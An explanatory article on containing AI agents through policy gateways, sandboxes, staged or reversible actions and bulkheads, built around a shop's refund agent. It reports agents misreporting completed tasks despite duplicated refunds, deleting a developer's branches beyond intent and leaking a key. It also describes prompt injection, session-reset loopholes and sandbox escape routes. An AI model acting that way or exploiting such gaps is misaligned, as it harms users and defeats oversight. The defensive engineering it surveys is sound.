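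A gateway can use both fixed rules and a judge. In AgentCore, a fixed rule can refuse a call when a separate safety filter gives it a high enough score for prompt injection, though the score is still a judgement. For the shop, it makes sense to have fixed rules cap the amount refunded and a judge look for undeserved refunds below the cap. Chenglin Yang's tests of paired reviewers suggest that a rule and a judge are also less likely to miss the same cases than two judges would be.

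### Ten refunds of $90

A rule that limits each refund to $100 still allows ten refunds of $90, which lose the shop $900. Plain Cedar cannot prevent this by itself because it evaluates each request independently of earlier ones.

The gateway therefore needs a record of earlier calls. In August 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that Brooker helped to write, whose rules can count past calls or add up their amounts. If the shop forbids any refund that would take the past hour's total above $500, five refunds of $90 go through, for a total of $450. The gateway refuses the sixth, which would bring the total to $540, and the four that follow. A separate total for each order would be stricter if all the refunds were for the same purchase, since a second $90 refund would already take that order's total above $100.

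A limit that counts only completed calls can fail when an agent sends several at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Amazon's example of an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the gateway checks each one, so all three pass. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the gateway refuses the third. The shop's agent could exceed its hourly limit in the same way by requesting all ten refunds together.

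Agenra deducts from the agent's allowance before the tool runs and does not restore it after an error, so failed requests count too. A limit of one refund per order would have prevented the double payment when the payment service was slow to confirm. But if the first refund had actually failed, the customer would have received nothing until someone at the shop stepped in.

The record also has to cover the right period and the right calls. Dogwood's rules in AgentCore cover at most the past 24 hours of a single session, a series of calls that share an identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies this identifier and that a new session starts a new count. If the shop opened a session for each ticket, ten tickets could produce ten $90 refunds without any session's total exceeding $90. A firm limit for the whole shop therefore needs a total that the agent cannot reset.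 AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns customers not to treat a per-session limit as a security control against a caller who chooses the identifier.

Rules that depend on past calls are also harder to check. Amazon's tools for analysing Cedar do not work on Dogwood's rules about past calls, which is why the company made Dogwood a separate language. Shivakumar and colleagues show that widening a permission can block an action that was previously allowed. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the checker uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. The change also lets the agent delete A twice.

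Their software looks for such problems by comparing the old and new rules. In a test on 51 changes the researchers wrote, it approved all 21 that kept existing work possible and none of the 30 that broke it. These proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, so they do not cover simultaneous requests like the three transfers.

### Harmless calls that leak a key together

Adding up calls of one kind does not catch harm that comes from combining different kinds. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Brown University that involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project exposes the key. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

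Copying a file and publishing a project are both normal, so a gateway that checks each call separately would allow both. A rule strict enough to prevent the leak in every project, such as a ban on network access, would interfere with so much ordinary work that Adam and colleagues expect users to turn it off.

One remedy is to track where sensitive data goes. In Tether, someone labels the original file as sensitive, and any copy receives the same label. The agent can publish the project before copying the file into it but not afterwards, even though the command is identical. This works only if someone has labelled the file. It also causes false alarms, because a program that searches every file on a computer appears to have read the secret ones. Tether blocked 74 harmless runs, 17 of them because of such reads.

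A blunter method is to take tools away. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models a monitor that withdraws chosen tools once the agent has read untrusted text. For example, an agent could lose its email tool after reading a web page. But the refund agent would lose its refund tool when it opened its first ticket. The rule of thumb about privileges has the same problem.

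Rules can instead govern where an argument comes from. One of Amazon's examples permits a transfer only to an account the agent has looked up in the past hour. A similar rule for the shop would block refunds on order numbers the model had invented, but a hostile ticket could still get the agent to look up someone else's order first. Agenra's rules can be stricter and require a value to come from one designated lookup. If the shop took the order number from its own record of who wrote the ticket, the ticket's wording could not change the number.

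A gateway can enforce only the rules that someone has thought to write. Shivakumar and colleagues say that their checker cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy. In a second case that Liu describes, a developer asked an agent to clean up a project through an approved GitHub connection. The agent merged unfinished changes and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code), including one that existed only on the developer's side. Every action was permitted, though a gateway rule could have required approval for deletions. Liu argues that the agent also needs limits in the operating system, which apply even where no tool call passes through a gateway.

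## Sandboxes for code and commands

Suppose refunds at the shop rise sharply in October and the staff want to know why. The agent can't find out with its three tools, so the shop adds a shell, a program that runs typed commands and scripts. The agent can now write a script that compares thousands of orders. It can also read files, install software and contact other computers, as far as its user account permits.

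The gateway checks only the request to run a script, whereas a sandbox limits what the script can access while it runs. If the script tries to open the payroll folder, the operating system blocks the attempt, whatever the script was for.

But a sandbox cannot check whether a refund is deserved. If it lets the agent's code contact the payment company, a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund are the same kind of network traffic. An agent with both a shell and business tools therefore needs a sandbox for its code and a gateway for its other calls.

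Coding agents already combine permission rules with sandboxes. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code applies its permission rules to every tool before the tool runs, but its sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in file-editing tools and the feature that controls the user's screen run outside the sandbox, so only permission checks limit them.

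### Four kinds of isolation

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. Other programs request its services through system calls, such as the call to open a file. A bug in the kernel can let a malicious program take over the whole computer. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they let the code inside interact with the kernel of the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

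The table lists four kinds of sandbox, roughly from weakest to strongest. The start-up times come from *Sandlock*, in which Wang and Zheng (2026) compare their own open-source sandbox, also called Sandlock, with others. They timed only Sandlock and a standard Docker container, which took about 44 times as long to start, so the other figures are approximate.

| Kind of isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up time | What it protects |
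|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on one process (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp) | The kernel, installed programs and permitted files | 6–30 ms | Files and network connections that the rules exclude |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | 300 ms | The host's other files and programs |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small set of the host kernel's functions | 200 ms | The host's files, programs and kernel |
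| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and the software that divides it up | 100 ms | The host's files, programs and kernel, with help from the processor |

The lightest sandboxes use rules built into the operating system. On Linux, Landlock lets a program list the folders it may use and give up access to the rest. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that any program can restrict itself this way without an administrator's help. Every program it then starts inherits the restrictions, and nothing can remove them later. Seccomp limits which system calls a program can make, and bubblewrap shows it only some of the computer's files. Seatbelt does similar work on a Mac.

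These rules are convenient because the agent works on the user's own files with the user's own tools. But the program still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, and gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, point out that an attack through any permitted call can succeed. Tight rules also have to fit the program they restrict, and nobody knows in advance which programs an agent will run.

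A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and hides the host's other files and programs from it. Someone has to build and update this package, called an image, but it can then run on many machines. The container still uses the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one server and found that the container-based one exposed the server's own kernel. Any flaw in that kernel was therefore present in the sandbox.

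gVisor's documentation says bluntly that "containers are not a sandbox", since a single vulnerability can be enough to escape. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, puts containers in the same class as rules on one process, because both share the kernel. A loosely configured container may well be weaker than a tight set of rules.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, which intercepts every system call and handles it itself. If a script asks for its own process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own list of processes and the host's kernel receives no call. When gVisor does need something from the host, it makes one of a limited set of calls. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

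The drawback is that gVisor's developers have had to write their own version of Linux, and programs cannot use any feature they left out. System calls and file operations also take longer, though gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown in pure calculation. A script that opens thousands of small files would therefore run noticeably slower, but adding up a million order totals would take about as long as usual. For most agents, the delay is small compared with the model's response time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which covers agents in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond.

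A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. The code inside runs on its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate it from the host. To escape to the host, an attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates devices such as disks. Even gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but each one must reserve memory in advance and boot a full kernel. It also starts without the user's files, tools and logins.

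Stronger isolation doesn't always mean slower startup. MicroVMs reduce overhead by leaving out most of the emulated devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that one of them, Firecracker, starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, slightly slower than in Wang and Zheng's table.

Start-up time matters most when an agent opens a new sandbox for every command. For 50 short commands, start-up would take a total of 0.3 seconds with Sandlock, 5 seconds with Firecracker and 15 seconds with Docker, based on Wang and Zheng's figures. An agent that keeps one sandbox open for a whole session starts it only once, but damage from one command can then affect the next.

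The order of strength is only approximate, because products of the same kind differ. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the microVM product E2B limited its own process on the host to 55 system calls, but microsandbox, another microVM product, had no such filter. gVisor's limit was 84 calls. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that virtualisation hardware does not make a system safer by itself, because the code that imitates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. gVisor's developers have an interest in making this argument, but the missing filter in microsandbox supports it.

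No kind of isolation protects what is already inside the sandbox. gVisor's developers say a trusted database gains little from a sandbox, because an attacker who breaks into the database already has the users' data. If the shop copies its customer records into a sandbox and lets a script edit them, a bad script can corrupt every record without escaping.

The right level of isolation depends partly on who shares the computer. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when hostile code from many customers runs on the same hardware. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use isolated computing such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data. On a single developer's laptop, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use lighter restrictions on processes.

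### Why files and the network both need limits

The shop's script has to read order records, which include customers' addresses. If the sandbox limits only files, the script can send those records to any server. If the sandbox limits only the network, the script cannot send anything itself, but it can change files anywhere on the computer. These may include settings for software that runs outside the sandbox with normal network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes the same argument for both limits in Claude Code.

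Limits on reading are often loose. In the sandbox that Anthropic documented in May 2026, commands could by default write only in the user's working folder but read almost everything on the computer. Unless the user blocked access to a password file outside that folder, only the network limit would stop a script from sending the file out.

Network limits are harder to write than file limits. Landlock can restrict network traffic by port, a numbered channel for a kind of traffic, but not by destination, so a rule that allows port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, allows almost every website. Claude Code instead blocks direct connections and sends all traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against an allowlist.

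A list of domains is still a coarse control. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the domain name but does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out. Sandlock can also limit the type of request and the URL path. For example, the shop could let a script download exchange rates from a site but not upload anything to it. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the program in the sandbox accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read its requests.

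### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products differently, depending on where the code runs and whether the typical user could judge what it does.

The claude.ai chat service runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the design mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and isolates customers from each other. This isolation makes the agent less useful, because it cannot open files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

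Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, where it needs access to the project and its tools. It originally relied on permission prompts, but users approved about 93% of them, so Anthropic added a sandbox built on Seatbelt for Macs and bubblewrap for Linux. Commands can read files and write in the workspace without a permission prompt, but the sandbox denies network access by default. Anthropic has published the sandbox's code so that others can inspect it.

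In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Where the sandbox replaces approval, a command can still ruin files in the workspace without anyone agreeing to it first.

Claude Code's boundary also has exceptions. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside, and the decision goes back to a user who may be tired of prompts. Administrators can disable this option. The May 2026 version also failed open by default. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran commands without one.

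Claude Cowork does general office work, often for people who don't write code. Anthropic concluded that it could not expect them to judge shell commands, so the sandbox had to work without relying on their judgment. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. That code can access only two folders on the user's computer, one the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. Passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain, outside the virtual machine.

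Users can give Cowork read-only access to a folder, full access, or permission to change files but not delete them. Cowork is designed to confine the damage to the chosen folder if Claude misbehaves, at least until the user connects other tools.

**Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine.** In the first version, the harness that runs the loop was inside the virtual machine, along with code execution. No program on the host could let a command run outside it, whereas Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides this for each command. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Now that the loop runs on the host and only code execution stays inside, Claude can still respond and help the user find the fault.

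Anthropic says moving the loop outside the virtual machine had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code can access. This is plausible, since a harmful command does its damage where it runs. However, the protection now depends on the loop sending every command into the virtual machine.

### Codex and Sandlock

Codex's design resembles Claude Code's. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which sets what commands can do, from the approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask. Users can choose a read-only mode, a mode that also allows changes in the workspace, or full access with no sandbox.

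By default, Codex commands have no network access and can write only in the workspace. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also listed protected folders within the workspace, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's settings. A command that ruins the current files therefore cannot erase the saved versions the developer would use to restore them.

The cloud version of Codex uses containers and works in two phases. During set-up, the container can use the network and the user's secrets to install software. In the second phase, the agent runs, offline by default. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so the agent cannot leak them even if the user later allows internet access.

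Windows needed a different solution because it had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why OpenAI rejected two of the available options. Windows' AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may use any program on the computer. Microsoft's disposable virtual machine offered stronger isolation, but it would have separated Codex from the user's actual files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it.

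OpenAI's first prototype tried to block network access by changing the settings that tell programs where to send their traffic, but some programs would ignore those settings. The final version runs commands under a separate user account, and the Windows firewall blocks that account's outgoing connections. The block works even if a program ignores the settings, but setting it up requires an administrator's permission.

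The open-source runtime Sandlock builds on Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces rules that are known before a command starts, such as which folders it may read. A small supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run. For example, it can let a script use the network to install software, then cut the connection when testing begins.

Sandlock can also divide a job into stages with different access. In the shop's investigation, one stage with no network connection could read the order records and pass monthly totals to a second stage, which uploads a report. Sandlock would stop the second stage from reading the records, but it would not check whether the first stage had included customers' addresses with the totals.

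Wang and Zheng ran ten simple checks, such as trying to write outside a permitted folder, and Sandlock enforced its rules in all of them. This shows that the rules work as written, but it is little evidence that Sandlock would stop a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng also exclude flaws in the host's kernel from the threats they consider.

### Tools that have to run outside

Some tools do not work in a sandbox. Claude Code's documentation lists Docker, which manages its own containers, and Watchman, which tracks file changes. Anthropic suggests exempting Docker so that it runs outside the sandbox. Only the permission rules then restrict Docker commands.

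Cowork had a similar problem with local MCP servers, some of which have to communicate with other software on the user's computer, such as a database. Servers inside the virtual machine were also harder to audit, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Anthropic moved them onto the host, where it treats them like any other software that a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. A faulty server can therefore damage files that code in the virtual machine cannot reach.

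Inconvenience may also discourage people from using a sandbox at all. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and only 26 said they currently ran their agents in one. The 33 current and former sandbox users reported problems including networking (eight users), having to set up their tools again (eight) and sharing files (seven). The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's professional contacts and university forums. A third of the respondents worked in security, so use among developers in general could be lower.

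Making a sandbox easier to use can weaken its boundary. Prasakis's own microVM sandbox, SideKernel, automatically makes any network service started inside it available on the host, so a developer can open a test website in their usual browser. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could use the same feature to expose a harmful service.

### Security software that cannot see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. On a computer that runs Cowork, this software can detect the virtual machine but cannot inspect what happens inside it, because the isolation that contains Claude also blocks the security software.

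Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Cowork's activity but acknowledges that they don't replace live monitoring. If an agent began overwriting a shared folder at noon and the security team collected the logs at five, the team might not notice until then. Companies that have to monitor every computer may therefore find a virtual machine harder to accept than a weaker sandbox whose processes are visible on the host.

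Developers can restore some visibility by building monitoring into the sandbox. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes a feature that streams a program's actions to outside threat-detection software as they happen. Such features are less common among microVM products. Prasakis tested five, and only Docker's had a built-in way to see which internet domains the code had contacted.

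## Holding back and undoing side effects

A gateway checks each call when the agent makes it, but some mistakes become apparent only several steps later. By then the agent may have changed files and records in ways that looked fine at the time. A system can delay changes until it has checked them together, or keep a way to undo them.

Databases handle a similar problem with transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. When the shop ships a kettle, its database lowers the stock count and marks the order as shipped. If the computer crashes between the two changes, the database uses its own log to roll back the first. The changes become final at a point called the commit.

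*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to agents by treating a whole task as one transaction. However, agents break several assumptions behind database transactions:

- Database transactions are usually short, but an agent may work for an hour. If the database locked an order record for that long, nobody else could update it.
- A database can undo only its own changes. The payment company and the email provider keep no undo log that the shop can use.
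- Some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

In 1987, database researchers proposed "sagas" for long-running work, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. A saga is a chain of short transactions, each paired with an action that reverses it. Agents make sagas harder to write because they choose their steps as they go, so a developer cannot prepare recovery code for every possible sequence.

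Few agent systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it found and that even fewer agents could undo their effects on outside systems.

### Staging, snapshots and compensation

**Staging** holds a change back until a check approves it. File edits go into a private copy, and outgoing messages wait in a queue called an outbox. If the check fails, the system discards the edits and messages. Staging is the only one of the three techniques that works for irreversible actions, because the check comes before the action. It suits actions whose results the agent does not need straight away, such as sending an email, but not an order lookup, whose result the agent needs before it can continue.

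**A snapshot** is a saved copy of an earlier state that the system can restore. It suits files and databases under the operator's control. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's working folder and context at each decision, so the agent can return to an earlier point. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

In one task, a smaller model ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files. Without snapshots, the agent recreated the files with different contents; with snapshots, it recovered the exact files and kept its earlier repairs. The experiment measured how often agents finished their work, not how much harm snapshots prevented, and the agents learned from automatic tests when something was wrong. The system cannot reverse network requests or changes in outside services.

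**Compensation** counteracts one action with another, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. It suits outside services that offer the second action. Reversing a refund before the money arrives is also compensation, if the payment company lets the shop do it.

Perera and colleagues' software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative and, if neither works, compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The software left no stray bookings in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it failed all three with GPT-5.4. These samples are tiny. The design also has a clear weakness in that the software assumes a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it, which is true of an order lookup but not of sending an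 email.

The choice of technique matters for irreversible actions. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) did 500 runs of a workflow that should have been abandoned, for example because of a timeout or a failed tool, and counted the emails that were sent anyway. With compensation, 400 emails went out, and with restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work, 200 did. None went out with the three systems that held emails back. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid runs. But holding back an action works only if someone has labelled it correctly. When the researchers mislabelled email as reversible, 300 messages went out.

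### Making a call safe to repeat

Sometimes it is unclear whether there is anything to undo, as when the payment service was slow to confirm the shop's $40 refund.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "resolved" is naturally idempotent, but issuing a refund is not. A payment service can make refund requests safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. If the service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the original result without issuing another refund.

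The key has to stay the same across retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action's type and details, and an approximate time. The harness should store the key and reuse it, because if it recomputed the key after the approximate time had changed, the payment company would treat the retry as a new refund.

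*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents cope with such failures in 25,930 runs on simulated services. Without keys, an agent can check whether its first attempt worked before trying again. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, leading models almost always checked, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs.

Checking fails if the first request is still on its way. The agent looks for the refund, finds none and sends another, and then the original arrives. The same models duplicated 56% of actions in this situation. When the network itself delivered a request twice, they duplicated 74%, because no error prompted them to check.

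Waiting before the check helps only if the delay has a known limit. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, a two-minute wait brought the share of runs with exactly one action to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait brought it to only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys, agents reached 92% in about one minute.

Across all the failures Li tested, offering a key on every action that needed one cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In the late-arrival tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key the first time or changed it for the retry, so Li suggests having the harness manage keys.

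Automatic retries without keys raised the duplicate rate to 50%, because the software repeated the action before the model could check. Such retries can also put extra load on a struggling service. The shop can't rely on the agent to report duplicates either. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Cordon: one transaction for the whole task

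Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, stage everything an agent does in a task and check it as a unit. Their June 2026 system works in three stages:

1. While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a private copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each change or message.
2. Cordon then checks the changes, the outbox, the agent's permissions and the links between them.
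3. If everything passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the outgoing actions. Otherwise it discards them. It can also hold a particular action for a person to approve.

The record of links lets Cordon catch leaks that no single call reveals. For example, if an agent sends colleagues a summary of a log that contains a secret key, Cordon can trace the message back to the key. Cordon can also stop a clean-up command that deletes many files inside a folder where the agent is allowed to work. A sandbox would allow the command, but Cordon counts the pending deletions and cancels them if they exceed a limit.

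The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and data analysis. The risks included changes to sensitive files, leaked secrets and mass deletions. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late.

That comparison favours Cordon, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of harm their design can detect. They also compared it with imitations of other defences, not the products themselves. The results show that checking a whole task can catch harm that separate checks miss, but not how often such cases arise in practice.

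Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back a failed step's staged work, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not resume correctly in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of 15 trials.

Cordon's effect on speed depended on the reviewer's decisions. The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon, 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved every risky action and 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them. Rejection saved time because it ended harmful runs early, so these figures are a poor measure of how much Cordon delays harmless work. On subsets of two standard benchmarks without attacks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

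### Kairos: holding only what is in doubt

*Kairos* (October 2026) describes a system that lets most actions take effect immediately. Its rules list trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive that data. The system refuses any action the rules forbid. It allows an action if the important values, such as an email's recipient, come from trusted sources and the rules let the data go to that destination. It holds most other actions and decides on them later.

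Once Kairos holds one of an agent's actions, it holds the later ones with it as a group. It writes file changes to a private copy and delays outgoing requests, giving the agent a stand-in reply in the meantime. A reviewer, either a language model or a person, must decide before any held action becomes irreversible, and at the latest when the task ends. The reviewer can approve only actions the rules left undecided, so a mistaken approval cannot override a ban.

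Waiting gives the reviewer more evidence. Suppose a setup guide from an unknown source tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects include such scripts, so refusing to install them would often block useful work. Kairos lets the script run on the private copy. If it then tries to send out a private key, the rules block the attempt and the reviewer can discard the script.

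The developers tested Kairos against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. Against an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds, Kairos cut the attack success rate on another agent from 52.4% to 8.8%. The attacks that still worked targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions.

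When the developers made Kairos refuse everything its rules did not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, with no measurable gain in security. This is good evidence against refusing every doubtful action. But the test removed both the step that held actions back and the reviewer, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. The reviewing model increased token use, the amount of text that models process, by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them. The developers measured the delays on the real system but ran the security benchmarks on simulated tools that described each action by name. The real system receives only file operations and network requests, which give it less information about each action.

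The two designs differ mainly in how much they hold back and where they do it:

| | Cordon | Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| What it groups | The whole task | The first doubtful action and those after it |
| When it commits | After checking all the task's changes together | Before a held action becomes irreversible |
| Where it works | Between the harness and the tools | At the edge of the agent's virtual machine |
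| Main test | 45 workflows with harmful combined effects | Three prompt injection benchmarks |

Because of its position, Cordon has access to the name of each tool and the path from one result to the next, but someone has to describe what each tool reads and changes. Kairos needs no changes to the agent and treats network requests from scripts and tools the same way. However, it traces data by matching text, so it can lose track of a value the agent rewrites. The two systems' scores are not comparable because they come from different tests.

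### An error at the third step

A customer opens a ticket to return the kettle from order 5512. The shop's agent misreads the number as 5521, another customer's order. It edits two case files, changes that order's status to "return approved" and writes an email asking that customer to send the item back. A check then finds that the email's recipient did not open the ticket.

What the shop can undo depends on whether the system staged the three steps:

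| Step | Each step took effect immediately | The system staged all three |
|---|---|---|
| Edit two files | Restore the snapshot | Discard the private copy |
| Update the order | Write back the old status and cancel any return label the warehouse has issued | Discard the pending update |
| Send the email | Send a correction, since nobody can recall the first email | Delete the email from the outbox |

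With staging, the other customer never learns of the mistake. But staging does not make the final release all-or-nothing. If a task sends two emails and the second fails permanently after the first has gone out, the shop's software cannot recall the first. Mohammadi and colleagues limit retries and record which messages went out, so staff can deal with the rest.

### Delayed effects change what the agent sees

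The main objection to staging is that the agent continues as if the held action had already happened. Suppose the agent orders a return label from a delivery company and needs the tracking number for its email. If the system holds the order, the stand-in reply contains no real number, so the agent may get stuck or write an email that makes no sense.

Cordon lets the agent read from the private copy, so the agent sees its own file changes as if they were final. This works well for files, but it cannot produce a tracking number that only the delivery company can issue.

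Kairos limits the problem by holding fewer actions. If the agent needs a real reply, for example when it fetches a web page, the reviewer decides before the request goes out. If the reviewer later refuses a held action, Kairos notifies the agent that the action never happened, but it cannot remove the stand-in reply from the agent's context.

The developers' own results show that this makes agents less successful. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, agents that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual success, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. Without attacks, Kairos reduced the success rate on the same benchmark only slightly, from 53.3% to 51.7%.

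Zhuang and colleagues avoid leaving false information behind by restoring the agent's context along with its files. When they restored only the files, success fell from 87.8% to 65.9%. The agent also needs to remember why it went back, and success fell to 51.2% without a summary of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that such memories can become out of date, so its system separates general lessons from claims about the state it has undone. For example, if a rollback undoes the approval of an order, a note that the order is approved becomes false, while a note that a setting overwrites files is still useful.

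Atomix instead runs reversible actions immediately. In its travel example, the agent makes real bookings and gets real confirmations, while the system holds only the final email. If the trip falls through, the system cancels the bookings and deletes the email. The shop could do the same by ordering the label at once and holding the email that contains the label's number. The delivery company might see a label that the shop later cancels, but the customer would receive no email about it.

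## Bulkheads between tools, tasks and credentials

Staging and snapshots limit the harm from one agent's mistakes. A fault can also spread through something that several tools or agents share. For example, if a delivery company's service slows down, calls to it can tie up the shop's gateway until even customers with no parcel to track can't get refunds.

Shipbuilders faced a similar problem, because a hull with one open interior can sink from a single hole. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that designers divide a ship into watertight compartments, separated by walls called bulkheads, so that in theory it sinks only if enough compartments flood.

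*Release It!* (Nygard, 2007), a book on keeping large software systems running, applied the idea of bulkheads to software. Its introduction to the pattern (online as O'Reilly's *Pattern5.3 Bulkheads*) gives separate servers as the most common example. If a company runs four independent servers, a hardware fault in one does not affect the others.

A sandbox restricts a single program, while a bulkhead keeps two parts of a system from failing together. If two agents use the same payment key, cancelling it after a leak stops both, however well each is sandboxed. Separate limits on two tools can keep delays in one from affecting the other, even when both run in one process with no sandbox.

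### How one slow tool stops the others

Suppose the shop now runs many copies of its agent behind one gateway. The gateway has 20 slots, and each call in progress occupies one. The shop has also added a tool that tracks parcels through the delivery company.

Little's law gives the number of slots in use. As MathWorld's *Little's Law* states it, the average number of items in a steady system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays:

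slots in use = calls per second × seconds per call

The gateway receives 10 calls a second, and each takes 0.5 seconds, so on average 5 of the 20 slots are busy. Three of those 10 calls go to the tracking tool. If the delivery company's service slows down and each tracking call takes 30 seconds, tracking alone needs 3 × 30 = 90 slots.

The other tools occupy 3.5 slots on average, which leaves 16.5 for tracking. At three new calls a second, tracking fills those in about six seconds. After that, whenever a refund or a ticket lookup finishes, a tracking call may take its slot. Soon tracking calls hold almost all the slots, and every tool nearly stops.

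The gateway recovers only slightly when the first slow calls finish. If it serves calls in order, they take 9.35 seconds on average, because three in ten take 30 seconds and the rest take half a second. Its 20 slots can then complete about two calls a second, a fifth of what it receives.

Now suppose the gateway limits tracking to 5 slots. The other tools have the remaining 15 and need only 3.5, so refunds continue normally. The limit doesn't help tracking itself, which receives 18 calls every six seconds and completes only one. The gateway should refuse the excess promptly, because a queue would grow by almost three calls every second. An agent whose call is refused can at least tell the customer that tracking is unavailable.

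Limiting one tool also doesn't protect the others from each other. If the order database slowed down too, it could fill the other 15 slots. The shop could cap each of its four tools at 5 slots, which would guarantee each tool 5 slots. A cap of 10 would let busy tools use idle slots, but any two slow tools could fill the gateway.

Netflix built this kind of separation into Hystrix, a software library it released in 2012. Hystrix gives each outside service its own pool of threads, which wait for replies, so a slow service can use up only its own pool (InfoQ, 2012). Developers can instead use a counter of calls in progress to reject extra calls, but then the program cannot abandon a call that is taking too long.

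Agents can make overload more likely by sending many calls at once. *PeakBench* (2026) found that when agents identify independent calls, they tend to send them all together, without considering what the machine can handle. An agent asked to check 25 parcels might fill the shop's gateway by itself, even when every service is working normally.

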